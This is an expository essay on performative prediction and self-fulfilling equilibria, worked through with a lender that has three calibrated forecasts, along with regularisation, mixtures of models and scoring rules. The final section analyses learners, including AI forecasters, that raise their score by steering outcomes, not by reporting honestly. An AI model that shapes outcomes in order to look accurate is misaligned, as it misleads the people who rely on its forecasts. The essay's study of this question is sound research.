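# How Noisy Learning Selects Among Self-Fulfilling Equilibria

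## Models that change the data they learn from

A self-fulfilling equilibrium is a belief, forecast or policy that produces data confirming it. Such equilibria can arise wherever people act on a prediction before the outcome occurs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, add the example of a video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip and so displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a traffic service forecasts an empty road and drivers switch to it and fill it.

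Where the feedback is self-fulfilling, several different forecasts may each turn out correct, and some may be far worse than others for the people concerned. Treutlein and Hudson, in an Alignment Forum post about AI systems that answer forecasting questions, say that the forecast a learner finds will depend on where it starts and on the details of its procedure. Chance also matters, because real learners see a random sample of outcomes, and a run of unusual outcomes can push a forecast from one self-fulfilling value towards another.

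### From bank runs to retraining

People have worried for about a century that forecasts can change what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that invalidated it. Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) named the opposite case, in which a false belief evokes behaviour that makes it come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, and the bank fails because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Merton called the result a "reign of error" because the prophet can then cite the course of events as proof.

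The word "false" is a problem because there is often no fact of the matter before anyone acts. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) takes the case of police who attack an unruly crowd that then fights back. He asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, rather than whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. If the crowd would have dispersed had the police shown restraint, then the belief that it was violent was at least arbitrary. Biggs also requires that some of the actors get the causal order wrong and think their belief merely follows reality. Driving on the left in Britain fails this test because every driver knows that the convention rests on what other drivers expect.

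In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that they did not say how a forecaster would find one. In the early 1960s John Muth made this consistency between forecast and outcome a modelling assumption, called rational expectations. Under it, as Thomas Sargent explains in an Econlib entry, outcomes do not differ systematically from what people expected. For example, farmers plant according to the price they expect at harvest, and the acreage they plant helps to set that price. People who must keep forecasting the same price revise their rules until they have removed the avoidable errors.

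That assumption allows more than one set of consistent expectations. In a presidential address to the American Economic Association, Sargent (2008) describes governments that face several systems of expectations, good and bad, each of which they would have reason to confirm. He concedes that the theory does not specify who chooses among them. He also warns against relying on experience to eliminate the bad ones, because learners can settle on beliefs that fit everything they often observe but are wrong about what they rarely see.

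Evolutionary game theory offered a way to work out which equilibrium emerges. Biologists, including John Maynard Smith, developed it in the 1970s to study populations in which successful behaviour spreads without anyone reasoning towards an equilibrium. Around 1990, economists added small, persistent random mistakes to models of such populations and asked which states the populations would spend most of their time in as the mistakes became rare.

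Machine learning researchers took up the subject late because their field's standard theory assumes that models cannot affect the data distribution. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020 when they introduced performative prediction, the framework from which most of the current vocabulary comes.

### Deploying, observing, retraining

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a two-step loop in which someone fits a model to the current data and the data distribution shifts once the model is in use. Retraining on the shifted data begins the next round. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, and Grunberg and Modigliani already separated public forecasts from private ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says the shift happens whenever a prediction concerns people, which seems too strong.

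In the simplest case, the model is a single number p, the forecast probability of some event. The response function f(p) is the true frequency of the event once a forecaster has published p and people have acted on it. A machine learning model usually has many parameters, written together as θ, and makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features. For such a model, the distribution map D corresponds to the response function, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying θ. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deployment as an intervention in the sense of causal inference, in which whoever deploys the model sets a cause and D(θ) describes the effects.

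The basic framework assumes that the map has no memory, so deploying the same model twice gives the same distribution both times. This is a simplification, since borrowers who have lived through one credit squeeze may well behave differently in the next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey includes several extensions that let the response change over time.

The sensitivity L limits how strongly the data respond to the model. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most L times the distance between θ and θ′. Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. When L = 0, the model has no influence on the data, and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

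Two notions of a good model now come apart. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that follow from deploying model φ. Then

- θ* is *performatively stable* if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ;
- θ* is *performatively optimal* if Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

Stability and optimality differ only in the data on the right-hand side. A stable θ* is the best model for the data it produced, so retraining on those data returns θ*. An optimal θ* performs best when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. A learner can test for stability by fitting the best model to current data and checking whether it beats the deployed one. It generally has no such test for optimality, because current data do not show what would happen if it deployed a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers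 for this reason.

For a single forecast probability, a fixed point is a solution of f(p) = p. Suppose the loss is squared error and the lender, school or pollster has published p. A rival forecast q then has an average loss of

(q − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)),

which is smallest at q = f(p). Exact retraining therefore replaces p by f(p), and it leaves p alone only if the two are equal. Treutlein and Hudson prove that fixed points and performatively stable forecasts coincide for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every score on which, in expectation, only the true probability does best. The equivalence can fail for models of restricted form. A linear model may have the lowest loss of all linear models on its own data and still fit those data badly.

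### The same loop for policies

A belief can also make itself true through the behaviour it causes, without a published forecast. Merton applied this idea mainly to race in the United States. In one of his cases, trade unions kept out Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of these workers took jobs with strikebound employers, which gave the unions the evidence they cited. Merton treated later events as a test of his account, since strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in the industries where they had gained admission to unions. But a loop that appears to depend on a belief may be sustained by something else. In a parallel case of Merton's, white officials underfunded Black schools because they believed the pupils inferior. Biggs suggests that this belief may have been a rationalisation for hatred, in which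 case changing it would not have changed the policy.

In the union case the policy changed what people did. A policy can also leave behaviour unchanged and affect only which outcomes anyone observes. A lender that rejects every applicant from a certain district never learns whether they would have repaid, so a mistaken view of the district can last indefinitely. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The learner does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything it observes but may be wrong about actions it never tries.

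Often a policy does both things at once. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin data, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Models retrained on such records use data that mostly show how low-scoring students do with help and how high-scoring students do without it.

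### A lender with three correct forecasts

Suppose a lender forecasts the default rate p among its borrowers and sets its terms accordingly. As p rises, credit tightens: interest rates go up and refinancing becomes harder to get. Tighter terms push more borrowers into default. Let the true default rate be

f(p) = p − 1.4(p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.9).

The coefficients are invented, and only the function's shape matters. The function increases with p from f(0) ≈ 0.05 to f(1) ≈ 0.92, so it always gives a valid probability. It equals p exactly when the product of brackets is zero, at p = 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9.

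The slope at a fixed point shows whether a small error in the forecast grows or shrinks. The derivative is 1 minus 1.4 times the sum of three products, each of two brackets, and two of those products are zero at each fixed point. At 0.1 the remaining product is (−0.3)(−0.8) = 0.24, so the slope is 1 − 0.336, or about 0.66. At 0.4 it is (0.3)(−0.5) = −0.15, so the slope is 1.21. At 0.9 it is (0.8)(0.5) = 0.40, so the slope is 0.44.

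| Forecast and true default rate | Slope of f | Average squared loss | Situation of borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | Easy credit, few defaults |
| 0.4 | 1.21 | 0.24 | In between |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.09 | Tight credit, most default |

When the lender's forecast is between 0.1 and 0.4, fewer borrowers default than predicted, so retraining lowers the forecast. When it is between 0.4 and 0.9, more borrowers default than predicted, so retraining raises it. If the lender retrains on exact default rates, a forecast that starts at 0.30 moves to 0.283, 0.265, 0.245 and so on towards 0.1, while one that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.522, 0.550, 0.583 and so on towards 0.9. The sensitivity L in this example is the steepest slope of f, about 1.23 near p = 0.47. If L were below 1, there could be only one fixed point.

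Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that borrowers default as often as the lender predicts. One in ten defaults if the lender announces 0.1, and nine in ten if it announces 0.9, so comparing forecasts with outcomes would reveal no fault in either. The squared loss is 0.09 in both cases, so the training objective does not rank them either. As in Biggs's point about the crowd, there is no underlying default rate to appeal to, because f gives a rate only once the lender has published a forecast.

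Borrowers, though, are better off at 0.1 than at 0.9, so by their welfare 0.9 is the bad equilibrium. A bad equilibrium is a fixed point that is worse than another by some stated measure of welfare, and training loss does not measure welfare. In *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, Manso (2013) models ratings that affect the firms they rate and reaches a practical version of this conclusion, that agencies should consider both the accuracy of their ratings and the effect of those ratings on a borrower's chance of survival.

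A calibrated forecast can still have a high loss. Perdomo constructs a response function for which a calibrated forecaster has essentially the highest possible performative loss. The lender's middle fixed point is nearly as bad, since no forecast in the lender example has a squared loss much above 0.25. The performatively optimal forecast is 0. Announcing it would lower the default rate to about 5 per cent and the squared loss to 0.05. But the forecast would be false, because some borrowers would still default, and the next round of retraining would replace it with 0.05.

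### Four meanings of "selected"

Writers in different fields mean different things when they say that learning selects an equilibrium, and the lender's prospects depend on which meaning applies.

In the weakest sense, learning selects a fixed point if it returns there after a small disturbance. Under exact retraining, a small error in the forecast shrinks if the slope of f at the fixed point lies between −1 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson give this condition and show that learning by sufficiently small gradient steps needs only a slope below 1. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 qualify, but 0.4 does not. Learning would reliably avoid bad equilibria in this sense only if every bad fixed point repelled nearby forecasts. The lender's bad fixed point at 0.9 attracts them, and each retraining close to it removes more than half of the remaining error.

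One might instead count starting points. The mean dynamics are the path learning would follow if each noisy update were replaced by its average, and the basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which that path leads to it. Starts below 0.4 lead to the good equilibrium at 0.1, and starts above 0.4 lead to the bad one at 0.9. If all initial forecasts between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the lender would end up at the bad equilibrium 60 per cent of the time. But they need not be equally likely. A lender that takes its first forecast from a period of ordinary lending, with default rates between 5 and 20 per cent, always starts in the good basin. A lender that opens during a panic may start in the bad one. By this measure, a learner reliably avoids bad equilibria if nearly all plausible starting points lie outside their basins, which depends on the learner's circumstances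 as much as on its learning rule.

Suppose the lender updates after every loan, moving its forecast from p to p + η(y − p), where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The gain η is the weight on the newest observation. If the gain shrinks with experience, say from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, early loans count heavily, later ones hardly move the forecast, and eventually it settles. From a forecast of 0.2, a single default lifts the forecast to 0.6 if the gain is one half, well inside the bad basin, but only to 0.208 if the gain is 0.01. Because early outcomes are random and can move the forecast this far, two lenders with the same rule and the same starting forecast can finish at different fixed points. Learning selects a fixed point if the forecast converges to it with high probability, and reliably avoids the bad fixed points if the combined probability of converging to any of them is close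 to zero.

With a constant gain, the forecast never settles. It hovers around one fixed point until an unusual run of outcomes carries it across 0.4, and then it hovers around the other. We can measure the share of time it spends near each over a very long run. A state is stochastically stable if its share of that time does not shrink to zero as the persistent noise does. To avoid the bad equilibrium reliably, the forecast would have to spend a negligible share of its time there at the noise level the learner actually faces. Even then, borrowers may see little benefit, because a lender that starts near 0.9 could stay there for longer than any bank has existed.

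The lender's forecast returns to 0.9 after small disturbances, and the basin around 0.9 is the larger of the two. But neither fact determines how much time the forecast would spend near 0.9 in the long run. That depends on each basin's escape cost, a measure of how unlikely noise is to push the forecast out.

### Where the noise comes from

Some of the noise comes from the outcomes. Even a lender that knew the true default rate could not predict which borrower would default. At a rate of 0.1, the outcome of a single loan has a standard deviation of 0.3, as large as the gap between 0.1 and 0.4. When a rule updates after each loan, only the gain dampens this randomness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner analyse one version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train large models, that works like this. It draws one observation from the distribution that the current model has produced, adjusts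 the model, and deploys it again. Each random step therefore changes the distribution of the next observation, which does not happen when the data are fixed.

A lender can average much of this away by waiting for a batch of loans before it retrains. The rest is sampling error, which shrinks as the batch grows. At a true default rate of 0.1, a batch of ten loans contains five or more defaults about once in 600 batches. A lender that retrained from scratch on such a batch would land in the bad basin in one step. With batches of 100 loans, the chance of crossing into it falls below one in a hundred trillion.

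Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough data in each round, retraining enters a small neighbourhood of the stable point and, with high probability, stays there. Their conditions allow only one stable point, so the theorem does not cover the lender. The theorem's sample-size requirement is still informative, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A lender that retrained forever on batches of any fixed size would eventually draw a very unrepresentative sample.

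The other source of noise is departure from the learning rule, which random outcomes and sampling error leave intact. Someone may enter the wrong forecast by accident, and models of populations represent such accidents by a small mistake probability ε. The lender may also explore, which means deliberately departing from the forecast or the terms that now look best.

Departing from the current forecast can provide information that larger samples cannot. A lender that keeps its forecast at 0.9 observes f only at 0.9, however many loans it makes. Social scientists face the same problem when they test for self-fulfilling prophecies, and Biggs describes how they solve it in schools. They pick a few students at random, convince the teacher that these students have unusual potential, and compare their results with those of the rest of the class at the end of the year. Because the selection is random,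 any systematic difference in results must come from the teacher's belief. The lender could similarly publish a forecast of 0.3 for one round, despite its records. About 28 per cent of borrowers would then default, and with enough loans in each batch, ordinary retraining would bring the forecast down to 0.1.

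## When retraining has one stable outcome, several or none

Perdomo and colleagues proved that when feedback is weak enough, retraining cannot have several fixed points like the lender's. If retraining always shrinks the gap between any two deployed models by at least a fixed proportion, it converges to the same stable model wherever it starts.

### The condition for a single outcome

The theorem combines the sensitivity L with two constants that describe the loss function. When an observation changes by one unit, the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to the model's parameters) changes by at most the smoothness β. For every observation, the loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is the strong convexity γ. Each dataset then has exactly one best model, and a small shift in the data cannot move that model far.

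If ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1, exactly one model is performatively stable, and exact retraining converges to it from any starting point.

To see why, take two deployed models θ and φ, and let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that retraining produces from their data. Suppose for simplicity that neither new model lies on the edge of the permitted range.

1. G(φ) is the best model on φ's data, so the average gradient there is zero.
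2. Now replace φ's data with θ's. The two distributions are at most L‖θ − φ‖ apart, so the gradient at G(φ) moves away from zero by at most Lβ‖θ − φ‖.
3. On θ's data the best model is G(θ). Because the loss is strongly convex, the gradient at any other model is at least γ times the distance to G(θ). At G(φ) it is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

Putting the last two steps together gives

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

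Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two learners by at most ρ. If ρ is below 1, there can't be two different stable models, because retraining would have to leave the distance between them unchanged. Ten rounds reduce the initial error about a thousandfold when ρ is 0.5, but the same reduction can take almost 700 rounds when ρ is 0.99.

Below the threshold there is only one equilibrium, so noise can delay a learner or blur its position but cannot lead it to a different one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020), among others, later extended the convergence result to stochastic gradient descent on noisy observations. Near the threshold, though, noise greatly increases the amount of data needed. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies methods that must give a set of plausible outcomes containing the true one with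 a stated frequency. To guarantee that frequency at the stable model, such a method needs more data by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9. The lender's case suggests a reason, since an error of one percentage point in the estimate of f moves the estimated fixed point by about 1/(1 − L) points if the slope of f is close to L throughout.

All the assumptions matter. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without strong convexity, in which the loss is the outcome times the model parameter θ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome is always Lθ. If θ is positive, the best reply is −1, and if θ is negative, the best reply is 1, so retraining jumps between the two extremes forever, however small L is. Farina and Perdomo point out that the squared loss of a linear regression and the log loss of a logistic regression also aren't strongly convex on a single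 observation. One borrower's record does not determine all the coefficients. The theorem covers these methods only if the learner adds a penalty on large coefficients.

When the forecast is a single number, as the lender's is, the squared loss qualifies. Its second derivative is 2, so γ = 2. Its gradient is 2(p − y), which changes by 2 when the outcome y changes by 1, so β = 2. β and γ cancel, so ρ equals L, about 1.23. The slope of f exceeds 1 only for forecasts between about 0.23 and 0.70, but that is enough for f to have three fixed points.

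### Above the threshold

When ρ exceeds 1, the theorem no longer applies, but retraining can still converge, because ρ describes the worst response compatible with L, β and γ, and actual responses may be gentler. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using real records of 18,357 borrowers. Simulated applicants altered three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these changes were small and failed to converge when they were large. Updating by a single gradient step per round also converged at the lower sensitivities, although none of the sensitivities tested met their theorem's condition for that method.

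The direction of the feedback matters as well as its strength. The lender's self-fulfilling feedback lets retraining converge from every start, whereas self-defeating feedback can produce cycles. Suppose the true frequency is 1 − p whenever the forecast is p, so that ρ is exactly 1. The only fixed point is 0.5, but a forecaster that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

At that value, the location of a fixed point can also depend on details too small to detect. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare two worlds. Suppose, for example, that the true frequency is one percentage point above the forecast in the first world, up to a ceiling of 0.99, and one point below it in the second, down to a floor of 0.01. The only fixed point is then 0.99 in the first world and 0.01 in the second, yet at any given forecast the two frequencies differ by at most two points. For any fixed amount of data,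 if the gap is small enough, no learner can reliably tell which world it is in.

Retraining may also have no fixed point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half and always 1 otherwise, so no forecast is correct. A forecast of 1 produces the outcome 0, retraining lowers the forecast to 0, the next outcome is 1, and the cycle repeats. There is no fixed point here because the response jumps at one half. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists, even when ρ is large, if the data respond continuously to the model, the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range, and the loss is continuous and convex.

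Jumps of this kind could arise when people act on a cutoff, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds some level, but a cutoff need not cause a jump. In a lending model by Mahrous and Di Pietro, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, and receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of default. Moving the cutoff slightly affects only the applicants whose scores lie between its old and new positions. If a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is only 0.2. If all the scores fall within a tenth of that range, L is 2, and the data respond steeply but still don't jump. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore seems to go too far in describing the distribution map as discontinuous whenever people act on a cutoff.

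### Why a stable model can be hard to find

Once ρ is slightly above 1, probably no method, including retraining, can quickly find a stable model for every problem. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though finding one may be very hard. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and the best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

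The hard cases have a simple form. The loss is quadratic, and the data shift is affine, meaning a linear function of the model plus a constant. Each of the d parameters must lie between 0 and 1. Retraining gives the parameters a small push, whose direction depends on all of them together. A model is stable if each parameter either gets no push or is already at an end of its range and is pushed outward. Without the limits, one could find a stable model by solving a system of linear equations, but the limits mean that each parameter may sit at the bottom, at the top or in between, which gives 3ᵈ combinations to consider.

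The problem stays hard as the push weakens and ρ gets closer to 1, provided that the answer must also be more accurate. If τ is the permitted error, the hardness result holds for ρ of about 1 + 68τ, which is about 1.07 when τ = 0.001. For ρ = 1 or below, Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of parameters and the number of digits of accuracy, even though plain retraining can cycle there. They also prove, without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, that for some responses with ρ just above 1, a learner that can only deploy a model and see what retraining returns needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

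So no learning rule can be relied on to reach a stable model quickly for every pattern of response that only just violates the condition. A general theorem that learning avoids bad equilibria would need further assumptions about how people respond, because without them learning may not reach any equilibrium in a reasonable time.

The result concerns the worst response that mathematicians can construct. Real borrowers have no reason to respond that way, so the result does not show that stable models are hard to find in practice. With only a few parameters, the problem is hard only when extreme accuracy is required. Even for strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a better decision, Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard the standard version is and suspect that it may be easier.

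The lender can easily find a fixed point by bisection. It could publish 0.5, observe that more borrowers default than predicted, and conclude that a fixed point must lie above 0.5. It could then test 0.75 and keep halving the remaining interval. Ten accurate tests would locate a fixed point to within 0.001, but it would be the bad equilibrium at 0.9.

### Mixtures of models

Both non-existence and computational hardness concern single models. Farina and Perdomo avoid them by letting the learner randomise. It draws a model θ from a mixture μ, deploys it, and sees the data which that particular model produces. The mixture is performatively stable if, for every single model θ′,

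average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average of Risk(θ′, D(θ)),

where both averages are over θ drawn from μ. In words, no one model would have done better on the pooled data.

Alternating between forecasts of 0 and 1 in the threshold example does not meet this condition. Each forecast has the maximum squared loss of 1, while a constant forecast of one half would have had a loss of only 0.25 on the same outcomes. If the forecaster refits to all past outcomes instead of only the latest, its forecasts run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching one half. Drawing at random from a long run of these forecasts gives an average loss close to 0.25, and no constant forecast does appreciably better.

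Farina and Perdomo prove that this works for any no-regret algorithm. Regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss, on the same observations, of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero for every sequence of losses. Gradient descent has this property for convex losses if its steps shrink at a suitable rate. They show that the mixture giving each of the deployed models θ₁, …, θ_T equal probability is performatively stable up to an error of the regret divided by T. This holds for any distribution map, including one with jumps.

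The proof compares the learner's observed losses with its expected losses. In round t the learner deploys θₜ and then observes an outcome zₜ from D(θₜ). The regret guarantee ensures that, on these observations, the deployed models do almost as well on average as any fixed model θ′. Stability requires the same to hold for expected losses. Because the learner chooses θₜ before the outcome occurs, the difference between observed and expected loss in each round has mean zero given everything that came before. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, and their average tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The deployed models' average expected loss therefore exceeds that of θ′ by at most the average regret plus a term that tends to zero.

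The proof needs no assumption about the distribution map because a regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss. A population that reacts to forecasts is one such opponent, though usually not the worst one.

In the paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a second argument that stable mixtures exist. It uses a game in which the learner picks a mixture of models and a rival picks a single model to beat it. If the rival had to move first, the learner could copy the rival's model and so could not lose. When the loss is convex, the minimax theorem implies that the order of moves makes no difference. So for any margin, however small, the learner has a mixture that no rival can beat by more than that margin. This can fail without convexity, and Farina and Perdomo construct a loss for which every mixture loses to some rival by at least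 0.25.

These results guarantee that a learner can reach stability, but they do not determine which stable outcome it reaches. Suppose the lender publishes 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The average squared loss is 0.09, the same as for either forecast alone. Half of the borrowers in the pooled records default, so the best single forecast for those records is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture therefore passes the test, as does every other mixture of the two forecasts, including always publishing 0.1 and always publishing 0.9.

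Even a mixture of wrong forecasts can pass the test. Suppose the lender forecasts 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, when the true default rates are about 0.18 and 0.84. The mixture passes because its average loss is only 0.14, against 0.25 for the best constant forecast. A stricter test that let the rival respond separately to each published forecast would reject this mixture, but it would still accept permanent credit rationing at 0.9, where there is nothing to correct.

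Farina and Perdomo describe their result as explaining why common learning procedures do not produce runaway feedback loops. This is true for the lender only in the limited sense that a forecast climbing from 0.5 eventually stops at 0.9, and the learner's average regret can vanish along the way. But credit tightens until nine in ten loans fail, and a borrower would probably call that a runaway loop.

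Farina and Perdomo show that if ρ is at most 1, the learner can replace a mixture that meets a slightly stronger condition with a single stable model whose parameters are the mixture's average. The equal mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 meets the stronger condition, but the lender's ρ is above 1. The average forecast, 0.5, is not stable, because 52 per cent of borrowers default when the lender publishes it.

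### Forcing a single outcome

Since ρ has γ in its denominator, a learner can lower ρ by adding curvature to the loss. Regularisation adds curvature by penalising the model for moving away from a reference value. Statisticians normally use it to stop a model from fitting the noise in its data. Hardt (2026) treats it as a way to control feedback in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*.

In Hardt's main example, a video's average watch time is s + bh, where s reflects the video's quality, h is the platform's prediction and b is the strength of the feedback. If b = 1, each retraining adds s to the prediction, so the prediction grows without limit and no stable prediction exists. If b = 1.5, the stable prediction is −2s, a negative watch time, and retraining moves away from it. Adding a penalty equal to the squared prediction makes retraining converge to 2s. This prediction ranks the videos by quality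 if b is the same for all of them, although it does not equal the true watch time.

Here regularisation discards a meaningless equilibrium and keeps the useful information. Hardt's model cannot be used to study selection among several equilibria, because a response that is linear in the prediction has at most one isolated fixed point. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the lender's case, whether it does depends on the reference value.

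Suppose the lender minimises (y − p)² + λ(p − c)², where c is the reference value and λ is the penalty's strength. Retraining then replaces p with (f(p) + λc)/(1 + λ), and ρ falls to about 1.23/(1 + λ). Any λ above 0.23 guarantees a single fixed point. The results for λ = 0.25 are as follows.

| Reference value c | Only fixed point | True default rate there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
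| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The penalty removes the dependence on the starting point, but the equilibrium now depends on c, the value towards which forecasts are pulled. Pulling them towards 0.1 removes the bad fixed point and leaves the good one unchanged, while pulling them towards 0.9 does the reverse. The apparently neutral value of 0.5 leads to a default rate of 75 per cent. A lender that chose 0.5 to make retraining converge would have ruled out the good equilibrium without comparing the two.

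A guarantee of approximate stability offers little protection against this. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same remedy to policies that change their own environment. It shows that with a strong enough penalty, retraining converges to a policy that is approximately stable for the original, unpenalised objective. But for the lender, every forecast between 0 and 1 has a squared loss within 0.006 of the lowest possible on the data it produces, and the forecast of 0.70 in the table comes within 0.003. Approximate stability therefore rules out almost no forecasts unless the permitted error is very small.

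In models with many parameters, a regularisation penalty also changes which features the model relies on. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) finds strong evidence that suitably scaled regularisation helps in linear regression under feedback. It also warns that, in high dimensions, regularisation may lead models to rely on spurious features, especially when the feedback reinforces them.

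The lender could instead cap its published forecast. With a cap anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, the only fixed point is 0.1, where the forecast is exactly right. A cap of 0.6 would leave the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.4 and add a resting point at 0.6, where 64 per cent of borrowers default but the lender cannot raise its forecast to match. To choose a good cap or a good reference value, the lender needs some idea of how borrowers would behave under easier credit, and a lender stuck at 0.9 does not have that information.

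## Forecasters that match outcomes and forecasters that influence them

A lender that retrains on the latest defaults fits its forecast to them without accounting for how its earlier forecast helped cause them. A different learner might use that influence to lower its loss, since borrowers are easier to predict when nearly all repay or nearly all default. The two learners settle on different forecasts, and neither is trained to find the forecast under which borrowers do best.

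### Two slopes of the same loss

If the lender publishes p and a fraction q of borrowers default, its average squared loss is

p² − 2pq + q.

A learner that improves its forecast in small steps needs the slope of this loss with respect to p. If it holds q fixed while differentiating, and only then sets q = f(p), the slope is

2(p − f(p)).

If it lets q change along with p, the slope is

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p).

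The first version puts a *stop-gradient* on f(p), meaning that it treats f(p) as constant when computing the slope of the loss, even though f(p) depends on p. This slope is zero only when f(p) = p, so the learner can rest only at a fixed point. The second version adds a term for the forecast's influence, which is the rate at which defaults respond to the forecast, f′(p), times the effect of more defaults on the loss, 1 − 2p. At a fixed point only this term remains, and it is zero only if f is flat there or p is one half. Neither is true at 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9, so a learner that follows the full slope leaves all three.

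From 0.9, the learner moves in the wrong direction. The influence term there is −0.8 × 0.44, or about −0.35, so the loss falls as the forecast rises. The learner raises its forecast to about 0.98, where 92 per cent of borrowers default. Its loss drops from 0.09 to 0.074, but its forecast is now almost six percentage points too high and borrowers are worse off than at the bad equilibrium.

When it starts below about 0.48, the same learner falls to 0, the performatively optimal forecast, at which about 5 per cent of borrowers default. A learner that tried every forecast and kept the best would end at 0 wherever it started, and so would move borrowers out of an equilibrium that exact retraining never leaves.

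But this good result depends on the particular response function. Suppose the default rate were instead the mirror image, 1 − f(1 − p). The fixed points would be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and borrowers would still prefer 0.1. Announcing 1 would now give the lowest loss, and 95 per cent of borrowers would then default. Retraining would do better than before, since every start below 0.6 would lead to 0.1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses almost this mirrored function for a newspaper that forecasts a bank run. With the paper's numbers, squared loss is lowest when the newspaper announces that a run is certain, and the run then has a 95 per cent chance of happening.

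### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

Other ways of scoring forecasts might avoid the problem. Let S(p, y) be the score for forecasting p when the outcome is y, with higher scores better, and let S(p, q) be the average score when the event has probability q. A scoring rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and *strictly proper* if the two are equal only when p = q. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster that can't influence the outcome maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

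With a stop-gradient, a strictly proper rule still has exactly one best forecast when forecasts influence outcomes. If the true frequency stays at f(p*), that forecast is f(p*), so p* is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning p* = f(p*).

Oesterheld and colleagues study a forecaster that maximises S(p, f(p)) instead. They show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast. The problem remains even when feedback is weak. For example, if an event's frequency is 0.7 + 0.2p, the slope is only 0.2, and retraining quickly reaches the one fixed point, 0.875. But squared loss is lowest at a forecast of 1, when the true frequency is 0.9.

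A designer who knows the sensitivity L can reduce the error by choosing the rule. Let G(p) = S(p, p) be the average score of a correct forecast, and let g be the slope of G. At a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error is therefore small if g changes quickly compared with its own size. For the exponential function g(p) = eᵏᵖ, the ratio is 1/k everywhere, so the error is at most L/k. For the lender, k = 123 keeps the forecast within one percentage point of the true default rate. The mirror-image rule, g(p) = −e⁻ᵏᵖ, does the same.

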